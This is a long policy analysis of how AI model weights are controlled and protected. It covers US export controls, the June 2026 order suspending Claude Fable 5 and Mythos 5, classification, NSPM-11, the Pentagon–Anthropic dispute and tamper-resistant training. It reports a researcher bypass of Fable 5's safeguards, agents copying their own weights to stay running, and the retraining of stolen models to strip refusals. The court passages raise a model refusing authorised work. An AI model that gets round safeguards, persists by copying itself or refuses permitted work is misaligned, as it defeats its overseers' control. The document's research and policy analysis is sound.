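Copying a weight file to a server abroad is an export unless the file is unclassified, stays strongly encrypted from sender to recipient, and is not deliberately stored in Russia or a country under a US arms embargo.

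An export can also happen inside the United States. If a company shows controlled technology to a foreign engineer in California, the law treats this as an export to the engineer's home country (a deemed export). Green card holders don't normally count as foreign for this purpose. The regulations don't cover technology that anyone can freely obtain, so a developer that publishes its weights needs no licence.

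### The 2025 rule on closed weights

In January 2025, days before President Biden left office, the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, added the weights of advanced closed models to its list of controlled items. According to the law firm King & Spalding, the control covered closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ computational operations and exempted open-weight models. It also covered weights produced abroad on advanced chips made with American technology.

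Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each token. A model with a trillion weights, all active, would reach the threshold after about 17 trillion tokens. A 7-billion-weight model trained on 15 trillion tokens would use about 6 × 10²³ operations, which is some 160 times below the threshold. Fine-tuning adds very little to that total, so the rule would not have covered a small field model full of military secrets. The rule was based on the amount of computing used to train a model, which is a rough guide to its ability but does not show what it has memorised.

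The rule also addressed the possibility that a foreign firm could obtain model weights through a subsidiary in the United States. Faegre Drinker's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule Implementing Its Framework* describes a warning to American cloud companies about training an advanced model for such a subsidiary and then handing over the weights.

None of this took practical effect. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025).

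### The order of 12 June 2026

A year later, Commerce went further than the abandoned rule and restricted the use of two particular models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released on 9 June. Anthropic opened Fable 5 to the public with heavy safeguards, but gave Mythos 5, which has fewer, only to trusted partners in Project Glasswing. Because the two share the same underlying model, it was mainly Fable 5's safeguards that kept the public from using Mythos 5's ability to find and exploit software flaws.

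Researchers at Amazon found a way past some of them. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), their prompts got Fable 5 to identify several vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that demonstrated an attack. After the government learned of the report, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, ordered Anthropic on 12 June not to give foreign nationals anywhere in the world access to either model without a licence. He threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report.

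The US order blocking foreign access to Anthropic's two newest models also covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. It took effect immediately. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. Its older models stayed available. Chow (2026), in *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks*, called the order the first export control to target specific AI models. Ten days before the order, the president had signed an executive order that made government vetting of new models voluntary.

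The law firm Mayer Brown, writing on Mondaq, identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that lets Commerce impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation on military intelligence that lets Commerce tell a particular company it needs a licence because of an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, such as China and Russia. Lawyers call this notice an "is informed" letter, and Commerce can send one without first changing the public list.

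### Was the order lawful, and was it sensible?

The main legal difficulty is that Fable 5's users received only its answers, never its weights. In three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, Commerce had treated remote use of cloud software as outside export control, as long as the user received no underlying technology or source code. Congress was considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would give Commerce power over remote access. As Mondaq notes, the bill suggests that its sponsors thought Commerce didn't already have that power.

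The order's worldwide scope is another problem. The regulation on military intelligence concerns named countries, but Lutnick's order applied equally to a Canadian accountant and a Chinese officer. The government could answer that the officer would hide his name and location, and the resellers behind the distillation campaigns had already shown how easily customers in China could get around Anthropic's regional ban. But someone who can fake a location can probably fake a nationality too, so a nationality rule would mostly exclude honest foreigners.

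Six days after the order, four members of the House, two from each party, asked Lutnick for his evidence. In the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), they also asked whether Commerce had followed the consultation and public notice process that the 2018 law requires for emerging technologies, whether unrestricted models had the same abilities, and whether officials had first asked Anthropic to fix the problem voluntarily.

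Anthropic mostly disputed the facts behind the order. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the bypass as narrow and the vulnerabilities it exposed as minor and already known. Anthropic later found that every model it tested could write the same attack demonstration, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot. If this is right, the order denied foreigners an ability that a Chinese company already supplied. Anthropic ran these tests itself and had a lot of money at stake, though other companies could repeat them fairly easily.

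Anthropic also argued that recalling models over narrow bypasses would stop nearly all new releases if it became the general standard. It did not oppose government power to block a dangerous release, but wanted the law to set out a fair and transparent process.

The government had good reasons for concern, though it did not explain them. On 12 June, officials couldn't be sure that the bypass was narrow, and a broad one would have given anyone with a Fable 5 account most of Mythos 5's capabilities. Anthropic itself thought somebody would probably find a broad bypass eventually. A short pause while experts checked the Amazon report would have been defensible, but an immediate order that depended on nationality checks Anthropic could not carry out is much harder to defend.

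### How access came back

On 26 June, Lutnick lifted the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for a list of trusted organisations and for their and Anthropic's foreign employees. The letter, quoted in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic’s Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026), said he had "determined that appropriate safeguards are in place". Fable 5 remained unavailable, so the model with fewer safeguards came back first, presumably because the government knew who would be using it.

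In the meantime, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and blocks dangerous ones. Anthropic says the classifier stops the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases, but also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. The company promised the government earlier access to future models and faster reports of serious bypasses.

Lutnick ended the licence requirement for both models in a letter of 30 June, quoted in *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Cyber Security News, 2026). Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Mythos 5 returned only for a set of American organisations. Although it no longer needed a licence, Anthropic continued to consult the government about adding other partners, including foreign ones.

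OpenAI accepted a similar arrangement for GPT-5.6. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government asked the company to limit the first release to vetted partners. A request is quicker and easier to adjust than a licence, but it gives customers no formal decision to challenge in court.

### What the courts and later rules have settled

Legion LegalTech, an American company with Canadian employees, had built its product on Fable 5. It sued the government in late June, asking a federal judge in Washington to cancel the order (The Next Web, 2026). It argued, among other things, that Commerce had exceeded its powers under the 2018 law. Legion dropped the case after access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, so the judge never ruled on that argument.

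Anthropic won a separate case in August, when Judge Rita Lin found that the Pentagon had acted illegally by labelling the company a supply-chain risk, as NPR's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* reports. The ruling concerned retaliation for Anthropic's views on the military use of AI, and Lin did not decide whether access to a model is an export.

Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that the Commerce Department's rule of 19 November 2026 restricts Chinese companies' use of chips in some overseas data centres and removed the old entry for model weights from the control list. The rule's new licence requirements apply only to chips, so it does not control the transfer of finished weights to those companies.

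The November rule raises the same doubt about remote access as the June order did. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that Commerce had advised that providing computing capacity was not an export, and that the Remote Access Security Act had not yet become law. The public can comment on the rule until 19 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

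At the end of 2026, the export control list has no general entry for closed weights. The Commerce Department can still act against particular users, and a separate regulation bars Americans from knowingly supporting military intelligence services in countries such as China, including by providing a service. A supplier that discovered such a customer would have to close the account whether or not the model's answers counted as exports.

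### When the weights themselves are secret

Export law controls where a model can go, while classification controls who may see it. Under Executive Order 13526, the government can classify only information that it owns, controls or produced, or that someone else produced for it. An official must also expect that disclosure would damage national security. Most commercial models don't meet the first condition, because a company that trains a model with its own money on public text normally keeps ownership and control of it. Selling the Pentagon a license to use the model doesn't change that. The government therefore can't classify such a model just because it has become dangerous.

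Two laws are partial exceptions. The Atomic Energy Act restricts information about the design of nuclear weapons from the moment it exists, even if a private citizen worked it out, but this is only a small part of the information in a general model. The Invention Secrecy Act lets the government order that a patent application be kept secret, but it would rarely matter because developers don't patent their weights.

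An agency that fine-tunes a model on classified reports should assume that its copy is classified too, since the model may reproduce the reports' contents. The executive order on classification doesn't mention model weights, but it requires anyone who restates classified information in a new form to carry over its classification. The supplier's original stays unclassified. If engineers store the tuning in a separate file of extra weights, the agency can keep that file when the contract ends, and the supplier doesn't need the classified copy back.

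The tuned model can also stay secret for a long time. An official can remove the sensitive sentences from an old report before releasing it, but can't remove them from the model's weights. If one report in the training set has to stay secret until 2050, the cautious course is to keep the whole model secret until then, or to train a new one without that report.

Defence technical data is a separate category with its own regulations, which the State Department administers. It covers information needed to design, build, operate, repair or modify weapons and other military equipment, and much of it is unclassified. Unlike a model tuned on leave policies, a model tuned on missile repair manuals probably contains technical data if it can reproduce the instructions. No published American rule seems to specify how much a model must have memorised before its weights count as technical data.

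| Copy of the model | Classified? | Defence technical data? | What an export would require |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial assistant, bought unchanged | No | Normally no | Usually no licence, but Commerce can demand one by letter |
| Model tuned on secret intelligence reports | Treat it as secret | Only if the reports describe military equipment | Government approval for any foreign disclosure |
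| Field model tuned on unclassified repair manuals | No | Probably | Normally a State Department licence |
| Unmodified open-weight model | No | Normally no | No licence for the published weights |

The State Department's rules are stricter about foreign employees as well. Commerce looks at an employee's most recent citizenship or permanent residence, while the State Department counts every country where the person holds or has held citizenship. An engineer who was born in China and later became British can therefore still count as Chinese. A small supplier of field models may have to rule out some of its best applicants as a result.

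### Whom the criminal law deters

A person who steals a model tuned on secret data and gives it to a foreign government could face prosecution under the Espionage Act, which allows life imprisonment and, in some circumstances, death. The law protects information about national defence, so it applies more clearly to the tuned model than to a commercial assistant.

Trade-secret law protects the commercial model. Under the Economic Espionage Act, an individual can get up to 15 years in prison for stealing a trade secret to benefit a foreign government and up to 10 for an ordinary commercial theft. Prosecutors have to show that the owner took reasonable steps to keep the information secret and that it had economic value because it was secret. A developer that let hundreds of contractors download its weights would weaken the case, and published weights aren't trade secrets.

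Hacking law covers intruders but may not cover insiders who already have permission to access a model's weights. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a person does not violate the main federal hacking statute by misusing information they were entitled to access on a computer. An engineer who leaks a weight file they had permission to open could therefore avoid a hacking charge, but could still be charged with trade-secret theft.

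Prosecutors have used these laws to convict an AI company's employee. Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, began copying files about the company's AI chips and data centres to a personal account in 2022. The FBI arrested him in March 2024, and a San Francisco jury convicted him of economic espionage and trade-secret theft in January 2026. He took designs, not model weights, but the law would treat weights in much the same way. The conviction didn't return the files, and he had been copying them for about a year before Google noticed.

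Criminal law rarely reaches the people who direct such thefts. In 2014 American prosecutors charged five Chinese army officers with hacking US companies, but none of them has appeared in an American court. Police in Belgium arrested Xu Yanjun, a Chinese intelligence officer who tried to steal aircraft engine technology, when he travelled there. An American judge sentenced him to 20 years in prison in 2022, but he returned to China in a prisoner exchange two years later.

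The threat of prison should work better on someone like the employee behind the Miqu leak, who had a career to lose and apparently little to gain. It should also make insiders harder for a foreign intelligence service to recruit, because someone who might go to prison for decades will want more money or a safe way out of the country. Research on crime generally finds that people respond more to the chance of getting caught than to the length of the sentence. Keeping a good log of access to the weight files would therefore deter leaks more than adding five years to the maximum sentence.

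Some thefts never lead to a trial, because the government would have to discuss the stolen secrets in court. American judges can approve summaries in place of classified evidence, but an agency may still prefer to dismiss the employee quietly. A quiet dismissal protects the secret but weakens deterrence, because other potential thieves don't hear about the case.

### How the European Union differs

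The EU's 2021 dual-use regulation also combines a control list with checks on the user and the purpose. Sending software or technology electronically to someone outside the Union counts as an export, as does making it available for them to download. The common list has no entry for model weights as such. National authorities issue the licences, and a member state can add its own controls for reasons of public security.

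Europe has no general equivalent of the deemed export. A French company can normally show controlled technology to a Canadian engineer in Paris without an export licence, but it needs one to send the same technology to Canada unless a general authorisation applies. An order like Lutnick's would fit badly into this system because much of it concerned foreigners already inside the country. A chatbot user who receives answers but no software probably isn't receiving an export under the EU rules either.

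The European approach burdens employers less, but it is weaker against an employee who memorises a method in Paris and takes it back to their home country. The difference is smaller for a weight file, because the file still has to cross a border, and sending it abroad is an export under both systems.

### Who pays for the controls

In June, Anthropic's foreign employees lost access to the company's newest models, and Lutnick exempted them two weeks later. Some of them may well have worked on the safeguards that the government wanted Anthropic to repair, so a nationality rule can delay the repairs it is meant to encourage.

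Allies also lost access. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) says the sudden removal stunted their cyber capabilities. Armed forces that plan to fight together need to know that one government won't suddenly switch off the other's tools. Since 2024 the United States has let approved organisations in Britain and Australia exchange much defence technology without individual licences. It could give allied cyber defenders a similar standing exemption.

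The hard part for business customers is finding every place where they use the model. National Law Review points out that a sales platform or programming tool may automatically send requests to a restricted model, including requests from foreign staff. A company with 1,000 employees, 50 of them foreign, would have to connect its personnel records to each such tool or switch the model off for everyone, and many companies would switch it off. Legion's complaint shows that a small firm with Canadian staff could depend on the model for its whole product.

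The effect on open research depends on what Commerce does next. If it put closed weights back on the list, a university could publish a model without a licence but might need one to share an unfinished version with a foreign student. That would favour full publication over limited sharing. The June order may also have discouraged people from testing safeguards. Amazon's researchers reported a bypass and a global shutdown followed, so the next company to find a minor bypass might hesitate to report it.

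Anthropic has proposed scoring each bypass by how much ability it adds, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. Researchers could at least use a published scale to judge which reports were likely to set off an emergency. Commerce could also write a narrower rule. Mayer Brown suggests a temporary category on the control list that would define the technical abilities of concern for every developer. Suppliers could then prepare identity checks before a release, and Commerce could reserve immediate orders for cases where officials have evidence that a hostile service is already using the model.

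## What can contracts and AI safety laws require?

The armed forces buy most of their language models, so they can refuse to pay a company that guards its weights badly. They can set this condition for a model of any size, including a small one that no AI law covers. Laws on AI developers also apply to companies that sell nothing to the military, but as of 2026 they require fairly little weight security.

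### The June 2026 memorandum

President Trump signed NSPM-11, a memorandum on AI in national security, on 5 June 2026. The Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and several other departments have 90 or 120 days to do most of the work it requires.

| What the memorandum orders | Due in 2026 |
|---|---|
| A classified annex on sensitive matters | 3 September |
| A plan for computing capacity, including high-security sites | 3 September |
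| A joint strategy that sets baseline security practices for AI | 3 October |
| Partnerships with willing companies to protect their models, including from distillation | 3 October |
| Exchanges through which agencies share data and models | 3 October |

The partnerships could greatly improve the suppliers' security. The government offers to share threat intelligence, stage mock attacks, strengthen data centres and help vet staff. Vetting is the task that the SL5 standard's drafters most doubted companies could manage alone. However, Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) points out that the partnerships are voluntary. A supplier with poor security can therefore decline the help.

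By late November the government did not appear to have published the baseline practices or opened a model exchange. The agencies may still have met their deadlines, because by 3 October they only had to send the strategy to White House officials for review, and some of the work may be classified.

The closest public document is a list of ten practices that the NSA, CISA and the standards institute NIST issued on 16 October. Its title uses the term "super intelligence" because a September order told agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with it, according to ExecutiveGov's *NSA Outlines Zero Trust Model for Operational Technology*. The practices deal with AI agents that get out of control during training or testing. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (2026) reports that the list specifically mentions copying weights as one way an agent could keep itself running.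 The remedies include minimal access rights and a monitored gateway for all outside connections, which would also hinder a human thief. But the practices are voluntary, and nothing links them to NSPM-11.

### More suppliers, more copies

The memorandum also calls for several suppliers and quick access to their newest models. White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*, a fact sheet, blames the previous administration for dependence on single vendors. The worry is reasonable, since a military with one supplier has no replacement ready if the two fall out. Suppose each supplier has a 5% chance of dropping out in a given year. The chance that two both do is 0.25%, and for three it is about 0.01%, so most of the benefit comes from the second supplier. (These figures assume that the suppliers drop out for unrelated reasons.)

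Sharing one model among agencies puts more secrets at risk than buying many different ones. Suppose each site that holds a model has a 2% chance of losing it in a given year. If the Pentagon bought eight different models and kept each at its own site, the chance of at least one leak would be about 15%, but a single leak would expose only one of the eight. If it put the same tuned model on eight networks, the chance would be the same, but any leak would expose all the secrets in that model.

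NSPM-11 calls for exchanges that are accessible across multiple "enclaves" (separate protected networks) and leaves the choice of models to the agencies. The agencies could share base models and training methods quite freely, since these contain no secrets. A model tuned on secret reports should stay with the people who need those reports. This would give up some of the speed the memorandum is meant to achieve, because each agency would have to build its own document library.

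The memorandum tells agencies to close the gap between what the public can use and what their own staff can use. Faster delivery from suppliers also makes tampering harder to catch, because a team that receives a new version each month has less time to check it than a team that receives one each year.

### What the buyer can already demand

A company that wants to sell a cloud service to the government needs FedRAMP authorisation, and the Pentagon also requires authorisation at an Impact Level. Assessors check the service against a list of security controls, roughly 400 at FedRAMP's High level, and the company must keep reporting afterwards. Claude obtained FedRAMP High and Impact Levels 4 and 5 in June 2025, and Anthropic received a top secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions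 for Summary Judgment* (2026). Cloud accreditation covers the machines that serve the government, but not necessarily those on which the company trained the model and keeps its own copy.

The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) covers contractors' own computers. Level 1 has 15 basic requirements. Level 2, for firms that handle controlled unclassified information, has 110, and Level 3 adds 24 more to protect against state hackers. Many firms could at first assess themselves at Level 2, but the Defense Department planned to usually require outside certification from November 2026.

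CMMC protects the government's information, and the weights of an ordinary commercial model contain none. A developer could therefore certify the office network that handles its military contracts and keep the weights on another system, which the assessors never see. Contracts purely for off-the-shelf commercial products are exempt. The weights of the start-up that tunes a field model on unclassified repair manuals probably count as controlled information, so the requirements would cover them. The department has estimated that a Level 2 assessment costs a small firm about $100,000, not including the cost of meeting the requirements.

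Section 1513 of the defence authorisation act for 2026 requires the US Department of Defense to write a security framework for the AI it buys, covering theft, tampering and insider threats. The department may build on CMMC, its existing cybersecurity standard for contractors. It owed Congress a progress report by June 2026. No finished framework appears to be public, and the 2027 defence authorisation bill had not become law by October.

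MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* describes the department's new rules for programmers, which took effect on 8 September and still rely on its existing guide to tailoring security controls for AI. Programmers may put non-public information only into approved AI services on the department's own systems. For proprietary software, the supplier must agree by contract not to share the government's data and prompts or use them to train outside models, and must let officials audit the service. These terms directly address the risk that a commercial model memorises a military secret and repeats it to another customer. The rules cover only software development and do not protect against theft of the model's weights.

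The Pentagon can write standard contract terms for AI quickly. On 20 October it gave its buyers templates for checking that models are truthful and politically neutral, and told them compliance was mandatory, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon issues AI contract templates for unbiased LLM rules* (2026). Buyers could use a similar template for the security of model weights. It should set a Security Level for every copy of the weights, including the supplier's own, and bind subcontractors to the same level. It should also give the government the right to send in testers, and specify who erases the weights when the contract ends and how they prove it. A promise to pay damages is less useful because payment can't undo a leak.

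To avoid losing small firms, the buyer could start with suppliers whose models hold military data and give the others a year or two.

### Who controls a model after the sale?

NSPM-11 says that no company or adversary may have the ability to block, disable or degrade an AI system that troops depend on, or to materially alter it without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must, to the extent the law allows, end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the memorandum's policies. They can grant waivers for up to a year. Breaking Defense reports that the NSA uses Claude Mythos and that the memorandum allows a waiver for it.

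The rule grew out of the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. Since March 2025 the department had used Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national security work. Anthropic's terms allowed the department to use it for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a human decision. That autumn, during talks about putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department demanded permission for all lawful uses. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the bans on those two uses.

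Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to run lethal weapons on its own, and that existing law did not account for the surveillance AI makes possible. He repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. On 24 February, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told the company that its concerns were understandable but that other vendors would never hold a veto over the department. Three days later, he and the president began excluding Anthropic from government work.

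Hegseth had a serious argument. Elected leaders answer for military decisions, and a commander can't stop mid-operation to ask whether a supplier approves. A refusal that the supplier trained into a model might also first appear in combat, since no test covers every situation. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had run into refusals in 2025, though it was using the ordinary commercial Claude, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

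The government first claimed that Anthropic kept access to its models after delivery. Judge Rita Lin found in August that it did not, and the government no longer disputed this. Anthropic could not see how the department used Claude Gov and could enforce its terms only through the contract. The model contained a monitor that gave each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic could not read the scores and the monitor could not block anything. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Lin ruled that the exclusion was illegal retaliation for the company's public criticism.

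On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel exclusion. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the two courts applied different laws to the same facts. The law in the California case concerns sabotage by an "adversary", while the Washington law covers manipulation of a system by "any person". Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon reasonably feared Anthropic might design Claude to refuse work that the department considered authorised and necessary. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) adds that the majority saw no reason to doubt the company's good intentions but considered them irrelevant.

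In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. In its petition, quoted in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the company objects that the majority's reading could reach almost every government contractor. The administration opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely because in three major cases since 2018 the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

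The two rulings are easier to reconcile on the technology than on the law. A supplier decides how a model behaves by training it, but once the weights are on the customer's machines, the customer decides when and how to run them. The supplier regains some influence with each new version, unless the customer refuses the update.

Shutting the supplier out prevents an intruder from getting in through the supplier's access. But it also means the supplier can't notice if someone misuses or copies the model, so the government has to do all the monitoring itself. The risk scores in Claude Gov would help with this only if someone in the government reads them.

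The ban on disabling a model also affects two of the safeguards against theft. In confidential computing, whoever runs the key server can stop a model from starting, and whoever controls a remote lock on a field laptop can do the same. A supplier in either position would have the power that NSPM-11 prohibits. The fact sheet describes the ban as applying when there is no prior approval, which suggests that the government could agree to such an arrangement in advance. It would be simpler for the armed forces to hold the keys themselves, but the supplier would then have to trust them to protect its weights and would have good reason to ask for inspection rights in return.

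According to Mondaq, even ordinary safety training can count as manipulation under the Washington ruling. This gives suppliers a reason to remove refusals from their military versions. Doing so would make a stolen password more dangerous, because the model would refuse fewer of the intruder's requests. It would hardly change the harm from weight theft, because a thief with the weights could train the refusals away anyway.

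Anthropic gave the Washington court evidence that the dispute could lead to cancellations worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. A contractor can still use Claude for unrelated commercial work, but once an officer writes the exclusion into a contract, the contractor must make a reasonable effort to show that none of the work under that contract depends on Claude.

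In *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, Michael Horowitz, a former national security official, asks what the country gains from depriving itself of a leading AI company. Vinh Nguyen, also a former national security official, thinks Congress should set the limits on use. This seems the best solution, because a statute would bind every supplier and every administration, so neither suppliers nor the government would have to trust the other's idea of what is lawful.

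### What the law asks of developers

Four sets of rules apply to the companies that build the largest models.

| Rule | What it requires on weights | Who checks | Does it cover a military version? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order, 2 June 2026 | Nothing binding | The NSA decides which models qualify for voluntary testing | Only if the developer volunteers it |
| California, SB 53 | A public account of how the developer secures unreleased weights, which it must then follow | The state's attorney general | In part, but a conflicting federal contract takes priority |
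| New York, RAISE Act | Much the same, from 1 January 2027 | An office in the state's financial regulator, and the attorney general | Probably much as in California |
| EU AI Act | Adequate cybersecurity for the most powerful models and their physical infrastructure | The European Commission's AI Office | Not if the system is exclusively military |

The executive order mainly concerns what a model can do in a cyberattack. According to National Law Review (2026), the NSA's director uses classified tests to decide which models are powerful enough to be covered, and their developers may then voluntarily work with the government before release. Approved partners get early access. Under its own terms, the order cannot be read as creating mandatory licensing. It leaves powers under other laws in place, so the Commerce Department was able to require export licences for two Anthropic models ten days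 later.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies its main duties to developers with annual revenue above $500 million whose models took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. Each must publish a safety framework that includes its practices for protecting unreleased weights from outsiders and its own staff. "Unreleased" presumably includes the weights of a model that the public can use only through an interface. The state sets no minimum level of protection, but it can fine a developer up to $1 million for breaking its own framework, so companies may have a reason to promise little. Military buyers can still compare the frameworks and ask why one supplier promises less than another, although companies may redact details for security reasons.

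California's definition of catastrophic risk also excludes lawful federal government activity. New York's law closely follows California's and allows fines of up to $3 million for repeated violations. These laws may not last in their present form, because the White House has issued orders aimed at halting state regulation of AI.

The EU's AI Act goes further than the American state laws by presuming that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the states' threshold. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine a developer that breaks the rules up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

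The details are in a voluntary code of practice from July 2025, which gives companies a recognised way to show that they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, but Meta refused. A signatory has to state which attackers its defences should stop, and these must include insiders and outside groups that don't work for a state. It should keep a register of every device and place that holds the weights, encrypt the weights in storage, check the backgrounds of staff with access and bring in outside testers. A draft called for RAND's SL3, but the final text names no security level. Companies can adopt the code more easily as a result, but it is also harder to show that one has failed to comply.

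The code's security commitment stops applying to a model once it is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download. Open-weight models trail commercial ones by only months, so a developer might be free to weaken security for a commercial model within a year. That is sensible for the commercial model but would be a mistake for a version tuned on military data.

The AI Act doesn't apply to systems that a supplier sells, or a government uses, exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A company that also sells the base model to the public in Europe must still protect that model, which indirectly benefits the military. A purpose-built military model doesn't get this benefit, and neither does the small field model, which is far below every computing threshold and whose maker probably earns far less than $500 million. A European defence ministry that wants its models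 protected has to write the requirements into its contracts, as the Pentagon does.

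## What can still be done once a copy is out?

No contract or law can bring back a copied weight file. Before a theft, the owner can build the model so that a copy is less useful to a thief, or at least easier to trace. Afterward, the owner can work out what the thief has learned and change whatever that knowledge endangers. For a military model, the work after the theft usually matters more, because a foreign state has the skill to undo much of the preparation.

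### Safeguards that survive retraining

A thief can retrain a stolen model to stop refusing harmful requests, because developers add refusals after pre-training and leave most of the dangerous knowledge in the weights. A safeguard is tamper-resistant if it survives this retraining, or at least makes the retraining expensive.

Few safeguards pass that test. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models, including five with added defences against tampering, and got every one to comply with harmful requests while keeping most of its ability. Buyers can't easily look for models with better defences. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) found no mention of tamper-resistant training in the documentation of any model it analysed.

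Data filtering happens earlier, before pre-training. The developer removes material on a dangerous subject so that the model never learns it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens, and tried to keep some of them from learning biology relevant to weapons. Software flagged training documents that contained at least two terms from a list. The strictest version of the filter discarded all the flagged documents, 8 to 9% of the total. A milder version had a second program check some of them and keep the harmless ones. The filtering used less than 1% as much computing as the training.

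The team tested the models on a public set of multiple-choice questions about related but harmless biology. Always picking the longest answer would have scored 46%, so the team dropped questions that other models could guess from the choices alone. It also ran a harder version in which the model never saw the choices side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version. Filtering did not affect their general abilities.

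The team then trained the models further on the kind of text it had removed. The filtered models resisted this training for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added after pre-training. But they could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, and did well on questions that came with a passage containing the answer. Adding a second safeguard reduced this problem, though no defence withstood a combination of attacks.

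Later work suggests that 300 million tokens is a weaker barrier than it sounds. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that retraining on that scale would cost less than $100 for someone with suitable data and expertise. The paper's own tests used models that learn patterns in proteins instead of text, with up to 3 billion weights. Leaving viral proteins out of the training data made the models worse at predicting those proteins but barely affected their predictions for others. Further training restored the lost performance, at a cost of about $80 for the largest model. The main obstacles are therefore data and expertise, which would stop an amateur more often than a state laboratory.

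Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, made filtering stronger by removing individual tokens instead of whole documents. They used medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, predicted medical text about as badly as an ordinary model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing. When they removed whole documents, the model did only about as badly as an ordinary one trained with one-thirtieth of the computing.

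Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, combined filtering with active suppression. After every 50 steps of ordinary training, they took one step that made the model worse at medical text. A model with about a billion weights then needed 2.09 million tokens of retraining to catch up with an unfiltered one, 20 times as many as after filtering alone. That is still only about 21 novels' worth of text. (The figure isn't comparable with the 300 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, because the two teams tested different subjects and set different targets.)

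### Why filtering suits public models better

A company can filter weapons biology out of a public chatbot because hardly any of its customers need it. A military owner may want the abilities that filtering removes, such as understanding malicious code or answering questions about munitions. Filtering would then make the model less useful to its owner as well as to a thief. It also doesn't protect secrets that engineers add later by fine-tuning.

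One way round this is to put the sensitive ability in a part of the model that the owner can remove. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) added small modules to a model with 800 million weights. Training on cybersecurity papers mainly changed one module, training on virology papers another, and so on. Deleting a module removed most of the model's ability in that subject. A single training run produced five versions that performed about as well as five models trained separately on filtered data, with a fifth of the training compute.

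A supplier could use this method to sell the public a model without the cybersecurity module and give the full one to the military. The military could in turn delete the module from the model file on any device that an enemy might capture. It would have to do this before the device left base, and disabling the module would not be enough because a captor could turn it back on. Roland and colleagues used only about half a million tokens of retraining to test whether the deleted abilities would return, and they expect a better-equipped attacker to recover some of them. Larger models may keep the knowledge better separated. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), which tests a related method, found that less of the knowledge leaked into the rest of the model as the model grew.

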